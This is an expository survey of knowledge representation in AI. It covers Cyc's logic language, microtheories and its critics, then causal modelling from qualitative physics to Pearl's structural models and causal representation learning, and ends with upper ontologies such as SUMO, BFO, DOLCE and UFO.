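The relation comes first, as in Lisp. *isa* is the instance relation and *genls*, short for "generalizations", is the subclass relation. Written in full, each constant has a prefix, as in LessWrong's example (#$isa #$DouglasLenat #$AIResearcher). Question marks show variables, and a variable with no quantifier means "every". Inheritance is therefore:

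(implies (and (isa ?X ?A) (genls ?A ?B)) (isa ?X ?B))

A variable can also stand for a relation:

(implies (and (isa ?R TransitiveRelation) (?R ?X ?Y) (?R ?Y ?Z)) (?R ?X ?Z))

In English, the rule is that if R is a transitive relation, and x has it to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z. Once the rule is in place, the single line (isa genls TransitiveRelation) makes the subclass relation, genls, transitive, and anyone who adds "north of" or "ancestor of" can make it transitive with a similar line. Ordinary first-order logic does not allow a variable such as ?R to take the place of a relation, so a language that allows this is called higher-order.

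### Arguments in place of numbers

Almost everything in Cyc has some exception. The rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, for example, fails for heart surgeons. The builders first assigned each assertion a numerical certainty factor. Lenat gave 0.99982 as an example of a figure someone might make up when they know only that the probability is high. The larger difficulty was that any two numbers can be compared, and a million assertions contain about 500 billion pairs. If one person enters 0.9998 for the rule about noses and another enters 0.9997 for a rule about weddings, they have ranked the two rules without meaning to.

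The builders therefore dropped the numbers except where they had real statistics. Each assertion became true by default, and someone with a reason to compare two assertions could record in a third that the first was less likely than the second. To answer a question, Cyc looks for arguments on both sides and compares them. An argument is like a proof, except that it may depend on defaults, so a better argument may override it.

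Suppose Cyc contains the defaults that birds fly and that penguins don't, along with the facts that penguins are birds and Pingu is a penguin. It can construct one argument that Pingu flies because he is a bird, and another that he doesn't because he is a penguin. A rule that prefers arguments from the narrower class resolves the conflict. That rule can't determine whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because neither group is a subclass of the other. Cyc needs another reason to choose or has to leave the question open. Hanks and McDermott had complained that in such systems the preferences are the real theory. Cyc's builders could accept this because they meant to write down the preferences too.

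### Microtheories

At first the builders tried to word each assertion so that it held everywhere, and put them all in one pool. This is hard even for noses. The rule assumes enough light, an observer who can see and nothing in the way, and nobody wants to repeat all that in every rule about seeing. Guha's solution, which he developed in a Stanford thesis of 1991, was to group assertions that share assumptions into contexts, or microtheories. Following a proposal of McCarthy's, he used the operator *ist*, for "is true in":

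(ist DaylightMt (visible BobsNose))

(ist TotalDarknessMt (not (visible BobsNose)))

These do not contradict each other, because each is true in its own context. To use an assertion in another context, Cyc has to add, as conditions, any assumptions that the new context does not share. In a context with no assumptions about light, the first line becomes "if there is enough light, Bob's nose is visible".

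Microtheories also gave Cyc a way to represent beliefs without possible worlds. Fred, who will not consider that his son takes drugs, gets a context of his own:

(ist FredsBeliefsMt (not (takesDrugs Harry)))

Cyc can reason inside this context about what Fred will say or do, while holding the opposite of his beliefs to be true outside it. Cyc attributes to Fred only what it derives in the context, so he is not logically omniscient. His beliefs therefore depend partly on how long Cyc searches, as in bounded reasoning, which Halpern and Pucella call algorithmic knowledge.

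The third change of course also came from using microtheories. Philosophers have argued for millennia over the nature of time, cause and substance, and Lenat decided to proceed without settled answers. The group wrote several partial theories of time, each in its own microtheory, which together covered the common cases. One might treat a meeting as a single point on a calendar, while another divides it into parts. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already argued that a very large knowledge base can't be consistent throughout and needs only to be consistent locally. They pointed out that physics advanced for decades with contradictory wave and particle models of light. In ordinary logic, a contradiction within a single theory implies every sentence. Separate microtheories confine this problem to contexts that contain both contradictory theories.

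Cyc could store conflicting theories in different contexts, such as Hewitt's two models of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but a person or a further rule would still have to choose the right one for a given question.

### One language for people, another for inference

Brachman and Levesque had shown how quickly the computation needed for inference grows as a language becomes more expressive. CycL was about as expressive as a language could be, but it still had to answer questions in a reasonable time. Cyc's builders therefore gave it two levels. People read and wrote at the epistemological level, in a single logical language, without having to consider how Cyc would use what they entered. The heuristic level stored the same content in several forms and had special procedures for common kinds of inference.

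For example, the inheritance and transitivity axioms at the upper level imply that a lump of peanut butter is a tangible thing. To prove this, a general theorem prover would try to match the axioms against every *isa* and *genls* assertion it could find. A special procedure at the lower level instead follows the *genls* links upwards from PeanutButter until it reaches TangibleThing, without using the axioms. By about 1990 Cyc had some twenty such procedures and used general inference for whatever they did not cover.

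Lenat openly acknowledged that the group had given up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its knowledge, in order to keep an expressive language and reasonable speed. This choice suits a system that reasons by default, but when Cyc fails to answer, a user cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or stopped searching too soon.

### How much the top level matters

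Cyc had an upper ontology from the start, and Lenat later regretted the time the group had spent on getting its most general concepts exactly right. He came to think that a poor choice there only makes the knowledge base longer. His example was the ontology of EDR, the Japanese dictionary project, which he saw at a conference in Tokyo in 1986. By Lenat's account, EDR first divided things into those with souls and those without, and large trees had souls while small trees did not. Both kinds of tree have roots and need water and sunlight, so EDR's builders had to write each of these rules twice, while Cyc's had to write each only once, but Lenat thought the extra writing was no great loss.

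An awkward division of concepts seems to require only that some rules be repeated. The repetition can grow, because ten awkward divisions that cut across one another could split a single natural class, such as trees, into a thousand pieces, but in a language like CycL someone can always add a class of all trees and attach the rules to that. Repeating rules does not fix a false classification. In the 1970s, a story-writing program called TALE-SPIN represented falling as gravity carrying someone down, which made gravity a kind of agent. The program also had a rule that anyone in a river drowns if they cannot swim and have no friends to rescue them. As a result, when a character fell into a river, the program produced a story in which gravity drowned. To fix this, the builder had to take gravity out of the class of agents.

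### Smith and the missing middle

A longer version of *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. The same volume carried a reply by Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, Smith argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed plans for entering it, skipping the hard questions in between. In his view, they had no account of what a concept is or how a symbol comes to mean anything. They also assumed that people's knowledge consists mainly of explicit statements whose meaning stays the same wherever they are used. Smith held that meaning depends on the circumstances of use and on what the user is doing. For example, you can work out when to leave from "The meeting is at four" only if you know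 where you are and what time it is.

Smith also distinguished meaning that a system has for itself from meaning that people give it. An encyclopedia, for example, holds information only for its readers. Smith suggested that Lenat might do better to forget about intelligence and turn Cyc into the index for an enormous collection of text, a kind of active successor to the Dewey decimal system in libraries.

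Microtheories answer part of this by letting the same sentence be true in one setting and false in another. But they describe each setting in more sentences, and Smith doubted that description was enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum's best answer on the missing middle was Empirical Inquiry. They argued that people built useful things long before they had a theory of them, and that the quickest way to find out which questions matter is to build something large. Lenat was also closer to Smith's suggestion than he seemed in the dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* he gave the goal of AI as mental amplification, comparing it to the way a car amplifies our legs, and by 1995 retrieving information was high on his list of uses for Cyc. An amplifier can work well with borrowed meaning. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also wanted a system that would one day go beyond human knowledge by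 making its own discoveries, which a better library index would not do.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had made the point about meaning more general in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He argued that a machine with nothing but symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The person could never learn it, because each string of meaningless marks would lead only to another. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very difficult, but people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by relying on a language and a world they already know.

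One of Lenat's own criticisms of expert systems can also be made against Cyc. He had complained that "patient" might as well be a meaningless code to an expert system, because nothing connects it to the rest of the world. Cyc connects it to Person, Doctor and Symptom, but these are also symbols, and it is not obvious why linking a symbol to more symbols should give it more meaning.

Hayes would reply, correctly, that the links do matter because each further axiom rules out some unwanted readings, but no number of axioms can rule out all of them. Given any interpretation that makes all of Cyc's axioms true, we can pair every object in it with some other object, one to one, and reinterpret each name and relation to fit. If "Fido" meant Fido, and Fido is paired with the Eiffel Tower, "Fido" now means the Eiffel Tower, and "dog" means whatever is paired with a dog. Every axiom is still true because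 the pattern of relations among the objects is unchanged, so the axioms can fix that pattern but not which objects are in it.

Harnad proposed grounding a few basic symbols in the senses. A system would learn to recognize horses and stripes by their common features, perhaps with a neural network, and connect the names "horse" and "stripes" to what it recognized. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one. On this view most of Cyc could stay as it was, so long as something else connected its bottom layer of symbols to the world. Lenat and Feigenbaum more or less conceded that there was such a layer. They observed that metaphors in ordinary text ultimately rest on bodily notions such as up, cold, pain and taste. They planned to describe perception and movement only in enough detail for Cyc to understand people who perceive and move. That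 should be enough for Cyc to work out that a patient in pain may be short-tempered, but on Harnad's argument "pain" would still be a symbol that only Cyc's users understood.

### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks of MIT thought AI researchers were tackling problems in the wrong order. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to get from single cells to insects and mammals that can move around and survive, whereas human language and expert knowledge developed late and quickly. He inferred that moving and perceiving in a changing world is the hard part, and that reasoning should be fairly simple once those abilities are in place.

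Brooks also argued that whoever writes a knowledge base has already done the part that takes most of the intelligence. A program given the facts that a person can sit or stand on a chair can plan how to reach bananas hanging from the ceiling. But a real chair appears as a patch of shapes and colours, perhaps half hidden by a table. The program doesn't have to recognise the chair, or work out that its height matters for this task and its colour doesn't, because the programmer did so before the program started.

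Brooks's robots had no central store of facts. Each had several layers of simple control that ran at the same time, all connected to its sensors and motors. The bottom layer kept it from bumping into things, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. A robot called Herbert went round the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks found that an explicit model of the world mostly got in the way, and that it was better "to use the world as its own model", since a robot can look for a wall when it needs to know where the wall is.

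David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied in the same volume with *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He accepted that much behaviour needs no concepts, but argued that some tasks depend on things that cannot be sensed at the time, such as what another person will do next or what happened last year. Wellington's sadness is an example, because a robot in London could not have sensed that Napoleon had died on St Helena, or why his death mattered to the duke. The point about chairs is harder to answer. Cyc's users did the perceiving and typed in the result, so Cyc had no part in recognising a piece of coke, whatever it could do with the facts about coke.

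### Facts and know-how

Hubert Dreyfus rejected the idea that common sense is made of facts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), written with his brother Stuart, he described how people acquire a skill such as driving. A beginner follows rules, for example to change gear at a certain speed. A more experienced driver listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear when it feels right. The Dreyfuses held that the expert no longer uses rules, even unconsciously, and responds to each situation by its likeness to thousands of earlier ones. If so, an engineer who asks an expert for rules will be given the ones a beginner uses.

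In the 1992 introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus discussed Cyc using an example from Lenat and Feigenbaum: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." They asked how a reader knows that "it" is the dog, and how the answer would change if Mary had pressed her nose up against it. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining themselves standing there and wanting to get closer, rather than by looking up facts about dogs, noses and glass. To imagine this, they rely on having a body that has pressed against things. He thought nobody could finish writing all of this down as facts, because there are endless possible situations and people only produce the facts when somebody asks.

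One reply is that a program does not have to work as people do. Cyc could work out what "it" refers to from a stored rule that people press their noses against glass to see better, even if no reader ever thinks of that rule. Such a rule is enough for any single sentence, but Dreyfus objects that there will always be another sentence that needs another rule. Lenat preferred to treat the dispute as a question of how many facts the program needs. For practical purposes, he is right if fewer new facts have to be added as the knowledge base grows, as the 1985 plan predicted, and Dreyfus is right if the need does not fall.

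In his other reply, about the role of the body, Lenat cited a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described and called Madeleine. She was born blind, had never used her hands and could not read Braille, but she was intelligent and well informed, and had learned most of what she knew from books that other people read to her. Lenat took this as evidence that one can acquire common sense through language. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine had feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that moved around in the world, so she could imagine what the books described. Her case counts against the view that common sense requires sight or skilled hands, but it cannot show that words alone are enough, because she also had feelings and bodily experience.

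## Representing causes, 1977 to 2026

Rain wets the grass, and in a garden without a sprinkler, wet grass is good evidence of rain. In logic these become two rules of the same form:

Rain → WetGrass

WetGrass → Rain

Both rules may be true, and an inference engine uses them in the same way, but only the first goes from cause to effect. The difference matters when choosing an action. A program with the goal of making it rain could conclude from the second rule that it should water the lawn. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that seeing people with open umbrellas suggests that it is raining, but closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain.

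Combining the rules can also produce unwarranted conclusions. Suppose we add the rule Sprinkler → WetGrass and make the second rule above a default. When the sprinkler is running, the program concludes that the grass is wet and therefore that it is raining. The event calculus distinguishes cause from effect through its Initiates predicate, but only for events whose effects someone has listed.

### A furnace and a boiler

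People can explain how a machine works, and what may go wrong with it, without numbers. From the 1970s, researchers in what became known as qualitative physics tried to give programs this ability. *The Declarative Representation and Procedural Simulation of Causality in Physical Mechanisms* (Rieger and Grinberg, 1977) describes a home gas furnace as a graph of events joined by ten types of link. In the thermostat, a change in room temperature changes the length of a metal coil, which tilts a glass tube of mercury. The mercury is then unsupported on one side, so gravity moves it until it touches two pins and closes a circuit, which is one of the conditions for the gas valve to open. The paper puts gravity in a category of "tendencies", which produce effects without intending to, whereas TALE-SPIN had treated gravity as a character that could drown.

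Rieger and Grinberg's program could turn the graph into small procedures that triggered one another, and so simulate the furnace step by step. But they had written every link for that one furnace. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, who had worked with Lenat on the diagnosis of AM, wanted to derive a device's behaviour from its parts. In their 1984 account, each type of part has its own law, which must not depend on what the whole device is for. The law for a valve is:

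∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0

Here P is the pressure drop across the valve, A is the area of its opening, Q is the flow through it, and ∂ gives only the direction in which each is changing (up, down or not at all). If the pressure drop increases and the opening stays the same, the flow must increase. If the valve is closing at the same time, the signs alone don't determine how the flow changes. The equation doesn't specify a causal direction, so de Kleer and Brown found one by following a disturbance from part to part. Forbus later recalled that this approach suited electronics better than steam plants. A circuit keeps the same parts while it runs, but a boiler produces new steam.

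In *Qualitative Process Theory*, Forbus (1984) started from processes such as heat flow and boiling. Each process has conditions under which it is active and a list of the quantities it directly raises or lowers. Other quantities change through one-way dependencies. For example, a liquid's level depends on its amount. A program can then explain that the level is falling because the tank is draining, but not the reverse.

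Temperatures and pressures have no numerical values in this theory, only an order. Processes start and stop when the order changes, for example when water that was below its boiling point reaches it. Forbus noted that an earlier method of de Kleer's could predict that water over a flame gets hotter, but could not predict that it eventually boils. In one of Forbus's examples, a flame heats a can of water, and someone seals the lid if the water boils:

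| Stage | Active processes | What changes | What may happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame lit | heat flow | the water gets hotter | the water reaches the flame's temperature and everything stops, or it starts to boil |
| Boiling, lid sealed | heat flow, boiling | there is less water and more steam; temperature, pressure and boiling point rise | boiling pauses, the water runs out, or the can explodes |
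| Only steam left | heat flow | temperature and pressure rise | the steam reaches the flame's temperature and everything stops, or the can explodes |

Without numbers, nobody can tell from this which outcome will occur, but it does show that the can might explode. Benjamin Kuipers later proved that his program QSIM, which worked from qualitative versions of differential equations, never leaves out a possible behaviour, though it may include impossible ones.

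Processes also filled a gap in Hayes's theory of histories, in which two things can interact only if their histories meet. Forbus pointed out that two things can meet without interacting in a way that matters. For example, a large steel ball dropped through a flame usually falls just as it would have without the flame. Ruling the interaction in or out requires knowing what flames can do to steel.

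### Seeing and doing

A warning that a can might explode is more useful with a probability attached. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to reason with many probabilities at once, the Bayesian network, and set it out in a 1988 book. A network has a node for each variable and an arrow into each node from the variables it directly depends on. Each node also has a table with its probabilities for every combination of those variables' values. For the garden, with arrows from rain and sprinkler to wet grass, the probability of any complete state is:

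P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

The bar means "given". The saving is large when there are many variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint states, but if each variable depends directly on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to specify the probability of every state.

Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, the sprinkler runs on 10 per cent, independently of the rain, and the grass is wet exactly when at least one of these happens. The grass is then wet on 28 per cent of days (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20 to 71 per cent (0.20 / 0.28). Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it back to 20 per cent, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. The two rules at the start of this section could not produce this drop.

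But the arrows in such a network need not point from cause to effect. With only rain and wet grass, P(rain) × P(wet | rain) equals P(wet) × P(rain | wet), so an arrow either way gives the same probabilities. Pearl's later work, which he brought together in the book *Causality* (2000), replaced the tables with equations. A structural causal model has *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, each with an equation that determines its value:

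Rain = U₁

Sprinkler = U₂

WetGrass = Rain ∨ Sprinkler

The symbol ∨ means "or", and U₁ and U₂ are exogenous, with the probabilities above. The equations determine the graph, which has an arrow into each variable from those on the right-hand side of its equation. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right side determines the left. They trace the use of such equations to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

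An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. If someone wets the grass with a hose, the third equation becomes WetGrass = 1, and the first still determines whether it rains. Pearl writes this as do(WetGrass = 1). In the garden example, P(rain | wet) is 71 per cent, while P(rain | do(wet)) is 20 per cent, the overall probability of rain. Researchers have since tested whether language models can distinguish questions about observations from questions about interventions.

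The method assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which one can change without changing the others. This partly replaces frame axioms, because whatever is not downstream of the intervention stays as it was. The remaining equations carry the change forward, which produces its indirect effects. But somebody still has to write the equations, and a missing arrow in the causal graph gives wrong answers.

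### Which kidney operation works better?

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, reported how often different treatments for kidney stones succeeded. Success meant that after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 millimetres. Open surgery worked for 78 per cent of patients and a keyhole operation, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, for 83 per cent. The order reverses when one separates the patients by the size of their stones:

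| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large kidney stones. It looked worse overall because three-quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of keyhole patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

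In the causal graph, stone size has arrows to both treatment and success, and treatment has an arrow to success. The question for a hospital is what would happen if everyone got the same operation. That replaces the equation for treatment, so size no longer affects who gets which operation. If size is the only common cause of treatment and success, the answer is:

P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

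The sum runs over the two sizes. P(size) is each size's share of all 700 patients (51 per cent small and 49 per cent large), instead of its share among those who had a particular operation.

Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

Keyhole operation: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two success rates. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies it to the same figures and also finds open surgery better.

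The figures alone do not justify the adjustment. The same table could have had "low blood pressure after the operation" and "high blood pressure after the operation" in place of the two stone sizes. If the operations work partly by changing blood pressure, adjusting for it removes some of the effect that the hospital wants to measure, and the unadjusted 78 and 83 per cent could be the right comparison. Because the numbers would be identical, choosing the right calculation requires knowing what causes what. Even for the real data, the right calculation would be different if surgeons had also chosen the operation based on something else that affects recovery, such as the patient's general health.

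### Two children and a bottle

A patient whose keyhole operation failed might ask whether open surgery would have worked. This is a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. With a full structural model, one first infers the values of the exogenous variables, as far as possible, from what happened. One then replaces the equation for treatment, keeps those values and solves the equations again.

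The kidney-stone table is not enough to work out whether a patient whose keyhole operation failed would have done well with open surgery. Among patients with small stones, the keyhole operation fails for about 13 per cent and open surgery for about 7. If everyone for whom open surgery fails would also have had a failed keyhole operation, only about 48 per cent of the failed keyhole patients would have done well with open surgery. If there is no patient for whom both operations would fail, all of them would have done well. Both possibilities fit the success rates, and so does anything in between. This is why Schölkopf and colleagues list structural models, but not causal graphs with probabilities, as models that can be used to answer counterfactual questions.

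Counterfactuals also offer a simple definition of cause, but it fails when something else would have produced the same effect. Under this definition, which lawyers call the but-for test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause, but it fails the test because the bottle would have shattered anyway.

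Halpern and Pearl's definition handles this with equations for who hits the bottle:

SuzyHits = SuzyThrows

BillyHits = BillyThrows ∧ ¬SuzyHits

Shatters = SuzyHits ∨ BillyHits

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give the simplest version of the definition. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes X, the outcome does not occur.
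3. X = x contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the second condition.

Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, so we may hold BillyHits at 0. If we then set SuzyThrows to 0, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not pass this test, because the shattering would depend on it only if we held SuzyHits at 0, and the actual value of SuzyHits is 1. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds which variable to hold fixed. For this story, it returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit as causes, but not Billy's throw.

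Halpern and Pass argue that holding variables fixed is useful for more than getting the right answer about bottles. Suppose a person's gender affects a bank's loan decision both through salary and through a prejudice about who repays. A court that wants to consider only the effect through salary can hold the bank's opinion of the applicant's reliability fixed and ask whether gender still affects the decision.

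The verdict depends on which variables the modeller chooses. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) considers a model with only the two throws and the shattering, in which the bottle breaks if either child throws. This model does not distinguish Suzy from Billy, and both throws are causes under the earlier version of the definition, which the paper uses. Adding the two "hits" variables fixes this. Halpern and Pearl regard the dependence on the choice of variables as a strength, because arguments about causes in court are often about which description of the events is better.

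Upper ontologies mostly treat cause as a relation between events. SUMO, for example, has a relation *causes* that links one process to another, so someone could enter Causes(throw1, shattering1). This records a conclusion someone has already reached, and a program cannot use it to work out whether the bottle would have survived without the throw. But the ontology can represent each throw as an event with a time, a place, a thrower and a stone. In the structural model, SuzyThrows is only a variable with the value 0 or 1, and it does not identify the stone she threw as the one that hit. A system that had to explain what happened to the bottle would benefit from both representations.

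### Where do the variables come from?

Someone must choose variables such as stone size before Pearl's method can be applied. A camera supplies only the brightness of each pixel, and no single pixel causes much. Brooks had similarly complained that the programmer recognises the chair before the program starts. Schölkopf and colleagues observed that most work on causality takes the variables as given, and they called discovering them from raw data *causal representation learning*.

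*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the problem as an equation, X = g(S). The observations X, such as the pixels of an image, come from a few hidden variables S through an unknown function g, which gives different observations for different values of S. The task is to recover from X alone both S and the causal graph that connects these variables.

*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) states that hidden variables and their causal model cannot be learned from passive observations of raw data alone. For example, if two independent hidden variables follow the same bell curve, their sum and difference are also independent and follow bell curves, so the data fit either pair equally well. Brehmer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the variables and the model can be learned from pairs of observations taken before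 and after random interventions, even if nobody knows what each intervention changed.

A change of environment can also help. In the bell-curve example, suppose that in a second environment the first variable's variance (a measure of spread) doubles and the second's triples. The sum and the difference are now correlated, while the original pair is still independent, which is evidence for the original pair. If both variances had doubled, the two pairs would still be indistinguishable. One of several sufficient conditions in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) is that each hidden variable's variance changes by a different ratio between two of the environments. Other results, such as the one in *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025), require an intervention on every hidden variable. Even then, that paper guarantees only that the graph can be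 narrowed down to a set of graphs that would all produce the same data.

Researchers have trouble checking whether these methods work on real data, because they seldom know the true variables. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used an apparatus whose variables they controlled. It is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five settings determine each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary neural network trained on labelled examples could recover all five from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

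They tried three methods that did not get such labels. The first used data from interventions on each setting. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, its variables matched the true ones with a score of 0.891, where 1 is perfect. On real images it scored 0.285 and produced a very different causal graph each time they trained it. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the light source and the camera, which the method does not allow for. The second method combined images with sensor readings. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though a sensor measured each angle almost exactly. The third failed on the simulated images too.

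The result is quite different when someone supplies the variables. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used data from a tunnel of the same kind, but with a table of brightness settings and sensor readings instead of images. Its method correctly identified all 23 causal directions without information on which colour each intervention had changed. The two experiments are not a controlled comparison, since their methods and data differed, but they suggest that finding the variables is harder than finding the causal directions between them.

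Most other recent tests of recovery use artificial data. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic set, with about 200,000 simulated images and 3 million video frames whose true variables are known. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports recovery scores of about 0.95 on synthetic data, but uses real data only to test forecasts. Climate research follows a similar pattern. *Learning General Causal Structures with Hidden Dynamic Process for Climate Analysis* (2025) reports competitive forecasts from real climate data, and hidden variables that fit known phenomena. *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) trained a model on the output of a climate model. It accurately predicted temperatures in scenarios outside its training data, including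 how they respond to changes in greenhouse gases. Accurate forecasts don't establish that a model has recovered the true variables, because it can forecast well with the wrong ones.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct check in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. They treat each learned variable as a measuring instrument and test whether it responds only to the causes it is supposed to measure, as one might check that a thermometer does not respond to humidity. They applied the test to simulations and to real ecological video. Someone must still specify what each variable should measure.

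There may also be no single correct set of variables. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. A cook can treat a pan of water as one thing with one temperature, while a chemist may need to follow what is dissolved in it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) gives conditions under which a program can learn a less detailed model directly from detailed measurements, where earlier work mostly relied on an expert to propose one. But the learned variables have no names, and many of the guarantees do not determine their order or scale. Before using them in a knowledge base, someone would have to work out what each one represents, for example that the third is the angle of a filter.

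## Upper ontologies as shared standards, 1993 to 2026

Unlike variables that a program finds for itself, database columns have names, but people who combine databases find that the same name can mean different things. *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology* (Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst, 2004), a study for the US military, gives the example of "mustang", which may mean a horse in one file and a car in another.

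From the 1990s, upper ontologies were built mainly so that separate programs could exchange knowledge, the purpose Gruber described in 1993. Lenat had wanted general concepts so that a machine could understand what it read. An ontology meant for exchange has to define a few general terms carefully enough that two groups who have never met will classify the same thing the same way, but it doesn't have to contain enough knowledge to reason with. Sharing one could save a lot of work. Linking 20 databases directly means matching 190 pairs, while linking them all through one upper ontology takes only 20 links.

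The new purpose also made a bad choice at the top of an ontology more serious. Lenat thought such a choice only made a knowledge base longer. But if two groups choose differently, they can't simply pool their data, even if each system works well by itself.

### SUMO and its rivals

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, set up a working group to agree on one upper ontology. Ian Niles and Adam Pease, of the company Teknowledge, wrote SUMO as the group's starter document and released it in December 2000. According to *A Comparison of Upper Ontologies*, by Mascardi, Cordì and Rosso, Niles and Pease merged public material, including a library of ontologies at Stanford, the categories of the computer scientist John Sowa, and several formal theories of parts and boundaries. By 2006 SUMO had about 1,000 terms and 4,000 axioms,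 or 20,000 terms and 60,000 axioms with its domain ontologies. Its developers had also linked it by hand to all of WordNet, a large dictionary database that groups English words by meaning.

The working group never adopted SUMO or anything else as a standard, and by then SUMO had several rivals. Researchers in Leipzig began the General Formal Ontology (GFO) in 1999, mainly for medicine. From about 2002, the philosopher Barry Smith and others developed Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) for scientific data. An Italian laboratory built DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, to capture the categories behind ordinary language and common sense.

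Giancarlo Guizzardi and Gerd Wagner tried to unify DOLCE and GFO, but the result was another upper ontology, the Unified Foundational Ontology (UFO). Guizzardi, Fonseca and colleagues (2021) explain in *UFO* why a merger wasn't enough. DOLCE lacked a category that database designers need, one for kinds of thing. GFO's account of relations led to an infinite regress. If the marriage of John and Mary is a further thing that connects them, something must connect the marriage to John, something else must connect that connection to John, and so on. So GFO's axioms can be true only if there are infinitely many things, which is awkward for a database.

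### What every system has to decide

Most upper ontologies start by separating continuants from occurrents. A continuant, such as a table, persists through time and can change, and the whole of it is there whenever it exists. An occurrent, such as a wedding, unfolds over time, so that only part of it is there at any moment. DOLCE and UFO call them endurants and perdurants. This table shows the top categories of four systems, and where each has a place for some familiar things:

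| | BFO | DOLCE | SUMO | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top categories | continuant, occurrent | endurant, perdurant, quality, abstract | physical, abstract | individual, type |
| A table | material entity (continuant) | physical object (endurant) | object (physical) | object (endurant, individual) |
| A wedding | process (occurrent) | event (perdurant) | process (physical) | perdurant (individual) |
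| The colour of a rose | quality (continuant) | quality | attribute (abstract) | quality (endurant, individual) |
| A mathematical set | none | abstract | set or class (abstract) | abstract individual |

YAMATO, a Japanese upper ontology, distinguishes events from processes and allows a process such as walking to change its speed as it goes on. This departs from the usual view that an occurrent cannot change. On that view, if a man walks slowly and then breaks into a run, the event has a slow part and a fast part, but no single event has sped up.

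One can also do without continuants. In BORO, an ontology that Borgo, Galton and Kutz (2022), in *Foundational ontologies in action*, cite as an exception, everything concrete has four dimensions and extends through time as it does through space. Monday's stretch of a table is then a part of the table, just as its top is. Compare how the two approaches record that a leg belonged to the table on Monday:

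PartOf(leg4, table1, Monday)

PartOf(leg4OnMonday, table1)

The four-dimensional version doesn't need a separate place for the time, but in it nothing changes in the ordinary sense. The table has an early stretch with one leg and a later stretch with a different one, much as a road can be wide in one part and narrow in another.

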